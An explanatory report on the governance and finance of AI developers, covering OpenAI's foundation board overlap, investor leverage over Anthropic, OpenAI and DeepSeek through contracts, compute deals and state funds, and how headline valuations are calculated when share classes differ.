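The foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, which it is supposed to do if they put revenue ahead of the mission. The overlap between the two boards weakens this power, because most of the foundation's directors would have to vote to dismiss themselves. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the settlement is better than OpenAI's earlier proposal. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that OpenAI has to publish so little that outsiders can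 hardly judge how well it is governed.

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control illusory in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That now looks too strong. The old board did briefly remove Altman, and Kolter's testimony about delayed models came out after Weissman spoke. His criticism holds up better on matters other than safety, since there is still no public example of the foundation overruling the company on those.

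OpenAI says that it shares directors between the boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. This reasoning has some merit, because directors who sit on the company's board learn what it is planning, while a separate foundation board might depend on what managers chose to tell it, as Anthropic's trustees do. On safety questions, the company's directors also have the same duty in both roles, since they may consider only the mission. The harder cases come earlier, when someone has to decide whether a commercial question is also a safety question.

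The attorneys general allowed directors to serve on both the foundation's and the company's boards but limited the overlap. These directors must take yearly training in their separate duties, and within a year of the restructuring the foundation had to have a second director who did not serve on the company's board.

In September 2026, about a month before that deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the safety committee too, and he can attend the company's board meetings without a vote. (He will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government work.)

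Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition, which requires two foundation directors who are not on the company's board. It less clearly meets California's, which requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter, because Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. On a strict reading, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. California's attorney general may well accept an outsider, who is arguably more independent.

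Christiano adds technical knowledge that lets the committee question what OpenAI's staff tell it, but he changes the balance of votes very little. In July, OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and both run companies that are large customers of OpenAI. If nobody has left since, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and they could outvote Kolter and Christiano nine to two in any vote of the full foundation board.

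### A stock market listing and votes for founders

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a public offering on June 8, 2026. The company said, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it", and added that it had not decided on timing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing because of work on safety and alignment, and called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). Because the filing is confidential, outsiders cannot yet see how OpenAI would divide votes among its public shareholders.

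If OpenAI sold ordinary shares to the public, the foundation would keep its right to appoint directors, but the other shareholders could gradually remove them more easily as its stake shrank. If that stake fell from 26% to 15%, they would need about 78% of their own votes to dismiss a director, down from 90%. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing.

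Unlike Anthropic before its listing, OpenAI has announced no plan to give Altman or its other founders extra votes. Under the California agreement, any new share with a vote on directors would need the foundation's written approval. That clause does not cover shares that vote only on other matters, such as mergers and shareholder proposals, but the company's board, which the foundation appoints, would still have to propose them.

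The foundation can also give up its Class N shares. The California agreement leaves that decision to the foundation's board, where directors of the company apparently have nine of the eleven votes.

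## Influence without votes: contracts, computing power and state investors

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, according to the final prospectus cited in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). They hold non-voting Class N shares, so they cannot vote for directors. They may still have influence, because Anthropic runs its models on their computers, sells access through their cloud services and has an agreement with each of them for further funding.

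An investor without votes can influence a developer through four main channels:

- Staged funding: the investor promises a large sum but pays it in parts, as the company meets targets.
- Computing power: an investor that also supplies chips or data centers has a say in how much of them the company gets, and on what terms.
- Contractual rights: a contract may oblige the company to ask for the investor's consent, consult it or show it information.
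- The next round: a company that expects to need more money has a reason to keep investors happy.

### Funding that depends on targets

In March 2026 Google agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $30 billion. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Google had already paid $10 billion of this for non-voting preferred shares, and only the other $20 billion was conditional. A summary line in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) says that Google can tie all $30 billion to revenue targets, which seems too strong. Anthropic can request the conditional money until December 2030 if it meets conditions in certain computing contracts, and Google can defer the part tied to Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. In November Google bought another $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering, which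 counted toward the $20 billion and left $10 billion.

Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the published contract, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the target is $80 billion and Anthropic is on course for $82 billion, including $5 billion from a new model. If it holds the model back for more safety testing, revenue falls to $77 billion and Google can postpone its payment. The contract therefore gives Anthropic a reason to release on time, especially when revenue is close to the target.

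This pressure is weak at present. Anthropic says it has always exceeded such targets, and it expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the accompanying private share sale, nearly twelve times the amount Google could still defer. The clause would matter much more to a developer running out of cash.

Amazon will provide its remaining commitment of up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial contracts. (EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) says Amazon's quarterly report also gives the $15 billion figure.) The chipmaker AMD similarly agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and deployed its chips, and paid half of that in November. These targets give Anthropic a reason to take more of the investor's hardware. They don't directly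 reward an early release, since a data center used for safety experiments presumably counts as much as one serving customers.

Amazon's contract also caps its stake in Anthropic at 12%, and Google's cap is 14.99%. The caps limit how much of an investor's money can become shares rather than remain debt. They have little to do with control, because the shares have no votes. Before the listing, Amazon still held $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans that it could not fully convert without exceeding 12%. At maturity, it could have recovered such a loan by paying Anthropic less under their commercial contracts, which would have put pressure on Anthropic to keep some cash or revenue in reserve.

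Amazon can waive the cap at any time, so the cap does not protect Anthropic from a larger Amazon stake. Amazon owned 14.6% after the listing, so it had presumably waived the cap, though the contract may count shares differently.

### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Google and Microsoft contracts run until 2033 and Amazon's until 2036. Anthropic owes these minimums even if it doesn't use the computing capacity, although payments start only as the suppliers deliver it. It can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

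These terms make caution more expensive. If Anthropic decided that its next model was too dangerous to train, it would save almost nothing on computing and would have to find another profitable use for the machines. This would give it a financial reason to train the model even if nobody at Google or Amazon asked it to.

Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, offers up to $42 billion of credit that can only cover the rent on those chips. Rijo explains how it works:

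1. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee each quarter for the equipment.
2. Anthropic can give Broadcom a note, a promise to pay later, instead of cash. Broadcom never hands over any cash either.
3. The note carries 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Every quarter the interest goes on top of the debt.

A $1 billion note grows to about $1.56 billion in five years at 9% interest, or $1.90 billion at 13%. The notes make a slowdown easier at first, because Anthropic can keep its chips without paying rent, but harder later, because it needs revenue to repay the larger debt. They also favor Broadcom's equipment over other suppliers', since Anthropic cannot spend the credit elsewhere.

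A supplier can have influence over a company without owning any of its shares. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX's AI business. Once all of it is running, this will come to about $3.1 billion a month, more than double the average monthly minimum Anthropic owes Google. After early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX, whose Grok competes with Claude, will be able to withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing. SpaceX would probably use this power to ask for a higher price, if it used it at all. Still, no shareholder vote could affect Anthropic as much in so short a time.

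The cloud companies also bring in customers. Their marketplaces produced 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic's filing describes these companies as competitors.

Amazon would have a lot to lose by using its position against Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, calculated that the shares from Amazon's loans alone were worth $152.8 billion at the offering price, more than Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon over ten years. This makes threats to cut off computing unconvincing. It also gives Amazon a very large interest in Anthropic's share price, so Amazon may well make its views on releases known. Zinner notes that the contracts don't show any supplier putting pressure on Anthropic.

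### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The best evidence on contractual rights comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on internal documents up to September 2024. The staff removed many names and details to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which company had which right.

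The staff found at least one partnership in which the cloud company's executives could advise the developer, and at least one in which the cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. These arrangements let an investor hear about a decision and argue against it. The published text describes no right to veto a model's release, but the subject on which one cloud company could give input is blacked out.

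The exclusivity rights were firmer. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. At least one contract effectively prevented a developer from releasing a new model itself before the model was on its partner's cloud. Such a rule could delay a release until the partner was ready. It could also hinder a cautious launch, such as offering a model only through the developer's own service for a month to watch for misuse.

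The cloud companies also learned a lot about their partners. At least one saw weekly revenue figures and customer counts, and some had access to model specifications and development methods. One planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. An investor with this access could notice that a developer was cutting corners on safety, but the staff mainly worried that cloud companies would use the information to compete.

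The staff wrote that the partners had used their consultation rights to varying degrees. The staff were not studying safety and gave no example involving it.

### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their contract twice since the FTC's report. Microsoft (2025) published the main terms of October 2025, and Microsoft (2026) those of April 2026:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
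| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | OpenAI buys another $250 billion from Azure, Microsoft's cloud; Microsoft loses its right of first refusal | Microsoft remains the "primary" cloud partner |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Access for developers only through Azure; some other products on any cloud | Everything on any cloud, but Azure gets products first |
| License to models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
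| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until an expert panel confirms AGI | A share of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap |

The October agreement is probably the clearest case of an investor influencing a major decision without controlling the board. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) describes the new contract as the step that allowed this. Microsoft had no power to appoint or dismiss the nonprofit's directors, but OpenAI needed to change its contracts with Microsoft. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a longer license and the $250 billion order. The two companies needed each other, and OpenAI got more freedom in return.

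In the following months, Microsoft's exclusivity still affected OpenAI's deals with other companies. A joint statement by OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that certain requests to OpenAI's models had to run on Azure even when they came through a collaboration with Amazon. The April agreement ended this arrangement.

One term of the October agreement that bears on safety allowed OpenAI to publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. This implies that OpenAI had accepted contractual limits on what it could publish. The announcement doesn't explain the criteria or whether they were meant to serve safety or Microsoft's commercial interest.

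Under the other term, Microsoft's exclusive rights and revenue share would end once OpenAI reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft one to dispute it, which could distort a judgment about how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a system is. The expert panel reduced the problem in October 2025, and the April agreement went further by making the payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress.

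Microsoft may still be able to affect release dates. OpenAI's products must ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Read literally, this term would make OpenAI wait if Microsoft wanted to support a product but could not yet do so.

### The next funding round

Investors' influence through future funding depends on which side needs the other more. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's board discussed giving Sam Altman shares. The issue worried investors, who had no vote on it but did have money that OpenAI wanted.

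DeepSeek seems to have put pressure on its investors, rather than the reverse. In July 2026, weeks after its first outside round, the company was negotiating a second. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that this round was in doubt after posts about a transcript of a meeting with Liang Wenfeng spread online. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, and DeepSeek did not comment. If the leak was the reason, investors learned that they could lose their place by talking, though many still joined in October.

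Anthropic's position is currently closer to DeepSeek's, because it has plenty of cash and can now also sell shares to the public. But given its computing commitments, it may one day need Google and Amazon more than they need it.

### State investors

Unlike other investors, governments can also regulate an AI company and control what it imports. China's National AI Industry Investment Fund votes its 0.39% stake in DeepSeek, which is too small to swing a decision, but as a direct shareholder it can also demand information and sue. According to Jiang and Chen in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*, some people had wrongly expected a different state fund, which invests in chips, to lead the first round.

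Even a tiny state holding can come with special powers. In 2021, a state-backed firm took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a board seat. There is no public evidence that the AI fund got anything similar at DeepSeek, so the idea that its stake carries a hidden veto is conjecture.

Other state-backed investors have more money in DeepSeek than the AI fund does, but no votes. The state-owned phone company China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the October partnership's money, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). That gives it an economic interest of about 1.3% in DeepSeek, more than three times the AI fund's. China Mobile also runs data centers and could become an important supplier to DeepSeek, but no such contract is publicly known.

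The Chinese state's strongest leverage over DeepSeek is regulatory approval. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer a generative AI service to the public in China, so officials can delay a DeepSeek product whoever owns the company. Control over chips may also give the state leverage. Chinese media, citing the unverified transcript, reported that Liang spoke of relying on Nvidia's chips. Beijing can restrict their import or help a favored company get Chinese ones. The US government can restrict their export, so it also has some power over DeepSeek without owning shares.

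In return for licenses or chips, Beijing could ask DeepSeek to use Chinese hardware, give state bodies early access or stop publishing its best models' weights. However, there is no good public evidence that officials have made such a bargain with the company.

State money has gone into American developers too. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the investment firm Coatue had led its $30 billion round, with MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, among the co-leaders. Temasek, which Singapore's government owns, joined the next round in May, according to Anthropic (2026). Any influence the three funds have is not well documented, and no special rights for them are publicly known. An American equivalent appears to exist only as a proposal. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had called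 for a US sovereign wealth fund, amid popular discontent about AI.

### Release dates, safeguards and pauses

Release dates are the safety decision most exposed to these channels. Google's revenue targets give Anthropic a reason to release on time, while Microsoft's right to get products first could delay OpenAI's releases. The known cases suggest developers can still choose caution. OpenAI's safety committee obtained delays while OpenAI owed Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview when Amazon and Google were already major investors. However, it would be hard to catch a company that hurried a release to meet a funding target, because the targets are secret.

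Spending on safeguards is less directly exposed, since none of the known terms limits it, but none requires it either. It would be at risk if revenue fell, because Anthropic could not reduce its minimum payments to the cloud companies. Any savings would have to come from areas Anthropic could cut, such as hiring, research and optional computing, and safety work would compete with these for money.

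A company's ability to pause training depends on how long it could keep paying its bills. Anthropic's obligations for the twelve months after September 2026 come to about $18 billion a quarter. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion before the offering, which added about $117 billion. Even with no revenue, three months of those obligations would use only about 7% of the combined total. Anthropic would have other costs, but it would also keep earning revenue from its existing models during a pause.

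Anthropic's funders therefore could not stop it from pausing for a few months, at least while it has this much cash. Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing to mean that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. On that reading, Anthropic's rivals are a bigger obstacle to a pause than its investors are.

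## What a valuation means when shares carry different rights

Anthropic could raise about $117 billion in November while giving up only a small part of the company because investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion. DeepSeek's valuation in October was 615.5 billion yuan. Each valuation is the price of one of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, whatever rights the other shares carry. Nobody has paid that amount for the whole of either company.

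### From one share to the whole company

A post-money valuation is the price per share in a funding round multiplied by the total number of shares, including those issued in the round. Subtracting the new money gives the pre-money valuation. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, so its pre-money valuation was $900 billion. The new investors got 65/965, or 6.7%, of the company. If $965 billion had been the pre-money valuation, they would have got 6.3%.

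The other 93.3% of the shares were not sold. Pricing them like the new shares is reasonable if all shares have the same rights, but private companies usually sell investors preferred stock, which pays out before the common stock held by founders and employees.

Suppose a start-up has 90 million common shares and sells 10 million preferred shares at $10 each. The headline valuation is 100 million × $10, or $1 billion. If somebody later buys the company, the preferred holders can either take the first $100 million of the price or convert to common stock and take 10% of it. Suppose also that the company has an even chance of selling for $50 million or for $1.5 billion:

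| | Bad outcome | Good outcome | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New investors (preferred stock) | $50 million | $150 million | $100 million |
| Everyone else (common stock) | Nothing | $1.35 billion | $675 million |
| Whole company | $50 million | $1.5 billion | $775 million |

The investors paid a fair price, since they can expect $100 million back for their $100 million. But the company is worth only $775 million on average, so the headline valuation of $1 billion is 29% too high. A common share is worth $7.50 rather than the $10 implied by that valuation.

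Without the first claim, every share would be worth $7.75. The claim adds $2.25 to each of the 10 million shares that have it, but the headline valuation includes that $2.25 for all 100 million shares, which produces the extra $225 million.

A founder can therefore raise the headline valuation by offering new investors better terms. If this founder promised them at least $200 million in the good outcome, they could pay $12.50 a share, and the headline valuation would rise to $1.25 billion for the same company.

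### How much real headlines overstate

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, measured this effect in 135 US unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each company's shares from legal filings and modeled the value of each class. They worked in the opposite direction from the example above, starting with the price the newest investors paid and solving for the company value that would make that price fair.

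The reported valuations were on average 48% above the model's estimates. Fourteen companies had reported valuations more than twice their modeled values, and 65 had modeled values below $1 billion. Common shares were even more overvalued, by 56% on average, according to Poets&Quants (2020). The overvaluation matters most to employees, who often receive common stock or options on it and may judge their pay by the reported valuation.

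Some companies gave their recent investors much stronger protection than a simple first claim. In an earlier version of the study, Gornall and Strebulaev found that 14% of companies guaranteed these investors a return if the company went public, 24% let them veto a listing at too low a price, and 32% would pay them before all other investors.

The size of the overstatement depends on the model, which needs assumptions about things nobody can observe, such as how widely a start-up's value might swing. One check is the payments company Square, which had a headline valuation of $6 billion, a model estimate of $2.2 billion, and a value of $2.66 billion when it went public in 2015, excluding the money raised in the listing (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). The model's estimate was close to the listing value, but this is only one company, and Square's prospects may have worsened between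 its last private round and its listing. It is more reassuring that the result barely changed as the sample grew. In a draft with 116 companies, 53 lost their unicorn status, about the same proportion as in the final version.

However, the 48% overstatement can't be assumed for every AI company, because the sample predates the AI boom and the overstatement depends on each company's terms. A first claim is worth little when hardly anyone expects to need it, and it normally disappears when a company lists on the stock market and its preferred stock converts to common stock.

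### The price of a vote

Shares with equal claims on a company's money can have different voting rights. The voting premium is how much more a voting share costs than an otherwise identical non-voting share, as a percentage of the non-voting share's price.

The voting premium, the extra amount investors pay for a share with votes, is easiest to measure when voting and non-voting shares both trade on an exchange, as Alphabet's Class A shares and its otherwise similar non-voting Class C shares do. If Class A traded at $303 and Class C at $300, the premium would be 1%. The actual gap has generally been small, and at times Class C has been more expensive. Votes can't explain that, so other things, such as which class the company is buying back, must also affect the gap.

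Another way to estimate the value of control is to compare the price paid for a large block of shares with the market price. If a company's shares trade at $100 and someone pays $120 each for a 30% block that brings control, the buyer has paid a 20% premium, which comes to 6% of the company's market value. The buyer may think they can run the company better, or may hope to benefit personally, for example by steering contracts to another business they own. This method would not work at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg's super-voting shares lose their extra votes when he sells them to an outsider, so he can't sell his control as part of a block, even though it is worth a great deal to him.

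Votes held by outside shareholders are valuable mainly when they might decide an outcome. If two rival bidders each hold 45% of a company's votes, both will pay extra for the last 10%. If a founder already holds 50.1%, the remaining votes cannot change the outcome and investors have little reason to pay extra for them, so the voting premium can be near zero even though control of the company is worth billions. At Alphabet, outside votes could matter if Larry Page and Sergey Brin fell out, but investors presumably think this unlikely.

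Founder control can also cost investors money even when the premium on voting shares is small. Suppose investors expect a founder to waste a tenth of the company's value on pet projects. Voting and non-voting shares both fall by 10%, because holders of neither kind can stop the founder, and the gap between them stays at zero. The premium only measures the difference between two kinds of shares under the same founder. Measuring the cost of the founder's control would require comparing the company with a version of itself that had an ordinary board, which nobody can observe.

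In November, Anthropic sold Class A shares, which carry one vote, to the public and non-voting Class N shares to seven suppliers, both at $83 a share. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the two classes differ only in voting and conversion. The equal price is weak evidence about what a vote is worth, because the suppliers had agreed in advance to pay whatever the public paid. Still, one would expect the prices to be about equal, because the founders' 50.1% of the vote outvotes Class A anyway, and a Class N share generally gains a vote when its holder sells it to an outsider.

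### Reading DeepSeek's valuation

Reports of DeepSeek's June round, such as Read, in *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*, give a valuation above 330 billion yuan but do not specify whether it is pre-money or post-money. The company register makes post-money much more likely. Outside investors paid about 31 billion yuan and received 8.8% of DeepSeek, which implies a post-money valuation of about 352 billion. (One unnamed source gave 400 billion. Adding the whole 51 billion round to 350 billion produces almost the same number, so that source may have treated a post-money figure as pre-money.)

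The October figures are clearer. DeepSeek reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, which is almost certainly post-money. Subtracting the money raised leaves exactly 510 billion, which looks like a negotiated pre-money price. The new investors would then have received 17.1% of the company, against 14.6% if 615.5 billion were the pre-money figure. The June partnership's stake fell from 8.52% to 7.04% in the October round, so the new shares made up about 17.4% of the enlarged company, close to the post-money figure. On that basis, DeepSeek's price per share rose by about 45% between the two rounds.

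Liang Wenfeng supplied 20 billion yuan, nearly two fifths of the money raised, which makes the June price a weaker market test. An outsider who overpays for new shares loses most of the excess to the other shareholders. Liang had about 77% of the economic rights after the round, so he would in effect have kept about 77 fen of every yuan he overpaid. He therefore had much less reason than Tencent to bargain over the price.

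He may not have paid the June price. If his 20 billion yuan bought the shares he received in April, which is only a guess, he got a third of the company at a valuation of 60 billion yuan, about a sixth of the valuation at which the outsiders invested two months later. It is safest to ignore his money when valuing DeepSeek and rely on the outsiders' 31 billion.

The October round was a better test of the valuation, because no report mentions new money from Liang and outside investors put in more than three times as much as in June. But DeepSeek turned some investors away and refused to negotiate with most of the others, so it could probably have charged more. On the other hand, state-owned investors supplied about 27% of the money, and some of them may care about more than profit.

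The June investors also bought something worse than ordinary shares, since they cannot sell for five years and have no votes. The discount for the lock-up depends on how much extra return they want each year for being unable to sell. If they want an extra 5% a year, they should pay 1/1.05⁵, or 78%, of the price of a share they could sell at any time:

| Extra return wanted per year | Discount for a five-year lock-up |
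| --- | --- |
| 3% | 14% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 10% | 38% |

The discount for the missing votes should be close to zero, because Liang would have had a large majority even if the investors had held their shares directly. The investors should want some discount for losing a shareholder's rights to receive information and to sue, but probably a much smaller one than for the lock-up.

These discounts lower the headline valuation, whereas a first claim raises it. If the June investors did pay 22% less because of the lock-up, the price of shares without one would have implied a valuation of about 450 billion yuan for the whole company, not 352 billion. None of the reported terms gives the investors a guaranteed first claim that would offset the discount.

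The state AI fund received votes and no lock-up, so its price offers a rough check on whether the partnership's investors got a discount. The fund paid about 1 billion yuan for 0.28% of DeepSeek, a valuation of about 357 billion. The partnership paid about 30 billion for 8.52%, a valuation of about 352 billion. Allowing for rounding, these are the same price. If the partnership had received a 22% discount relative to the fund, the fund's 1 billion would have bought only about 0.22%.

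Investors may have wanted DeepSeek shares so badly that they ignored the restrictions. According to Read, the valuation surged within days of the start of fundraising in April. Alternatively, DeepSeek may have sold the state fund shares cheaply to gain the government's goodwill. In that case, the partnership's members may have received a fair discount, and the fund got the same low price plus votes and the freedom to sell.

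### Anthropic from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion

Investors in Anthropic's May round paid $589.01 for each Series H-1 preferred share, according to Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. In September Anthropic split every share into ten, as 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026) reported, so the equivalent price after the split is $58.90.

The offering price of $83 a share was 41% higher than the price in May, so someone who invested then had made 41% on paper. The headline valuation rose by 55%, from $965 billion to about $1.5 trillion. Much of the difference comes from new shares, and about $105 billion of the $1.5 trillion was cash that buyers in the offering and the private sale had just agreed to pay.

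The May shares came with a first claim equal to the price paid. This probably inflated the $965 billion valuation by far less than in the start-up example, since the claim would have mattered only if Anthropic had been sold or wound up cheaply before its listing six months later. The business itself was a bigger source of uncertainty. PitchBook (2026) calculated that the valuation required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, with 40% to 50% left after the direct costs of serving customers. If that margin fell below 35%, the company would be worth 70% to 81% less. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Oreskovic.

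Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) specifies that the $1.5 trillion valuation is fully diluted. This means it includes shares that do not exist yet but could, mainly through employees' options and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* explains that Anthropic expected to have about 13.09 billion actual shares after the listing. Adjusted for the larger final offering, the total is about 13.2 billion, worth $1.1 trillion at $83 a share. The fully diluted count is about 18 billion.

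Journalists used both counts, often without saying which. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that when Anthropic published its price range of $70 to $78 on November 10, valuations between $968 billion and $1.405 trillion appeared in headlines by midday, with both figures coming from the same filing. On the first day of trading, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion at $96 a share, which is consistent with 13.2 billion shares. But it listed only 7.58 billion shares outstanding, worth $728 billion at that price, so that count must leave out a large part of the stock.

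The fully diluted count is usually better for working out what fraction of the company one share represents, because employees will eventually receive most of the promised shares. It overstates the total a little, since option holders have to pay for their shares. It is also the right count for comparisons with May, because that month's $965 billion valuation implies 16.4 billion shares, close to the fully diluted count of 16.94 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026).

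The percentage of the company sold also depends on which shares are counted. The original 980 million shares were 5.4% of the fully diluted total, and existing holders sold 24 million of them, according to Anthropic (2026). The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million. The final 1.127 billion shares were 6.2% of the fully diluted total and 8.4% of the actual shares. Buyers paid $93.5 billion for them, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic.

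The share price has moved a lot since the listing. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed that day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They fell as low as $73.85 the following week and closed at $106.45 on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The latest closing price is $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), published on December 3.

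| | Price per share | Value of actual shares | Fully diluted value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offering, November 18 | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Low in the following week | $73.85 | $1.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Early December | $119.68 | $1.6 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

A price that thousands of people trade at every day is a much better market test than a private round. But it is the price of small parcels of shares, and the founders or Amazon would get less per share if they tried to sell their whole stakes at once.

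### When investors are also suppliers

The seven companies that bought $26.0 billion of Class N shares in November were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic buys from all of them, as Cape Fear Advisors points out, so some of their money will come back to them as revenue.

A supplier can afford to pay more for shares than they are worth to other investors if the investment also brings it orders. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares that an ordinary investor would value at $8 billion. If the investment brings $10 billion of extra orders, and 40% of that is profit, the chipmaker earns $4 billion on the chips and loses $2 billion on the shares. A headline valuation based on the price it paid would overstate the company's value to an ordinary investor by a quarter.

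How much suppliers' other motives distorted Anthropic's share price depends on who set it. Forge lists Amazon and the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix (or their investment arms) among the buyers in the May round, but also Fidelity, Sequoia and Blackstone, which do not make chips. If such investors paid the same price, the suppliers' motives can't have distorted it much.

In November the suppliers had even less influence on the price, because they had committed a fixed sum at whatever price the offering set. At $83 they received 38 million fewer shares than they would have at $74, the middle of the original range. They may still have helped indirectly, since Anthropic did not have to raise another $26 billion from the public.

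The circular flow of money makes both sides' results harder to interpret. When Google buys Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends the proceeds on Google's computers, Google reports revenue that its own investment helped fund. The computers are real, and Anthropic's customers use them. But if investors lost faith in Anthropic, it might have to buy less once its minimum commitments allowed, and its suppliers would lose revenue while their Anthropic shares fell in value.

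A company's valuation also affects its own accounts and those of its investors. Amazon added $50.5 billion to the value of its Anthropic preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, and Oreskovic attributes most of it to the accounting for its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. Amazon's notes convert into a fixed number of shares, so they become a larger liability as Anthropic becomes more valuable. If Oreskovic is right, the loss mostly reflects Anthropic's rising valuation rather than a failing business.

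Comparing valuations with revenue can also be misleading, because AI companies count sales made through cloud companies differently. When a customer buys $1 of AI output through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share, about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Two companies with the same sales and valuation could therefore report very different revenue, and the one that reports less would look more expensive.

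### What investors accepted, and what the price leaves out

Investors accept having little or no say if they expect to make enough money. DeepSeek's investors asked for more shares in October than the company would sell them, although they got no votes. The Associated Press' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported a price above the planned range and also described investors' weaker control at Anthropic. Axios had suggested in June that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could cause some investors to discount the stock.

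Some buyers may have discounted the shares because of the founders' control. The high price shows that any discount was too small to keep buyers away, but they might have paid $90 for the same company with an ordinary board. They also had few alternatives, because Anthropic was the first company to go public whose main business is frontier AI. Anyone who wanted shares in such a business had to accept the founders' terms.

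A high valuation does not show that a company is well governed, because investors will tolerate a bad structure in a business that is growing fast enough. Between late November and early December, Anthropic's share price rose by 62% from its low. No change in the founders' or the trust's voting rights was announced in that period, so the quality of its governance probably did not cause the rise.

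The price is an even worse guide to safety, because shareholders don't bear most of the harm that a dangerous model could do. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion could earn an extra $10 billion by skipping some tests, at a 0.1% risk of a disaster that would bankrupt it and cost everyone else $20 trillion. Shareholders would gain $10 billion and lose $2 billion on average, so the company's value should rise by $8 billion. Everyone else would lose $20 billion on average, which the share price wouldn't reflect.

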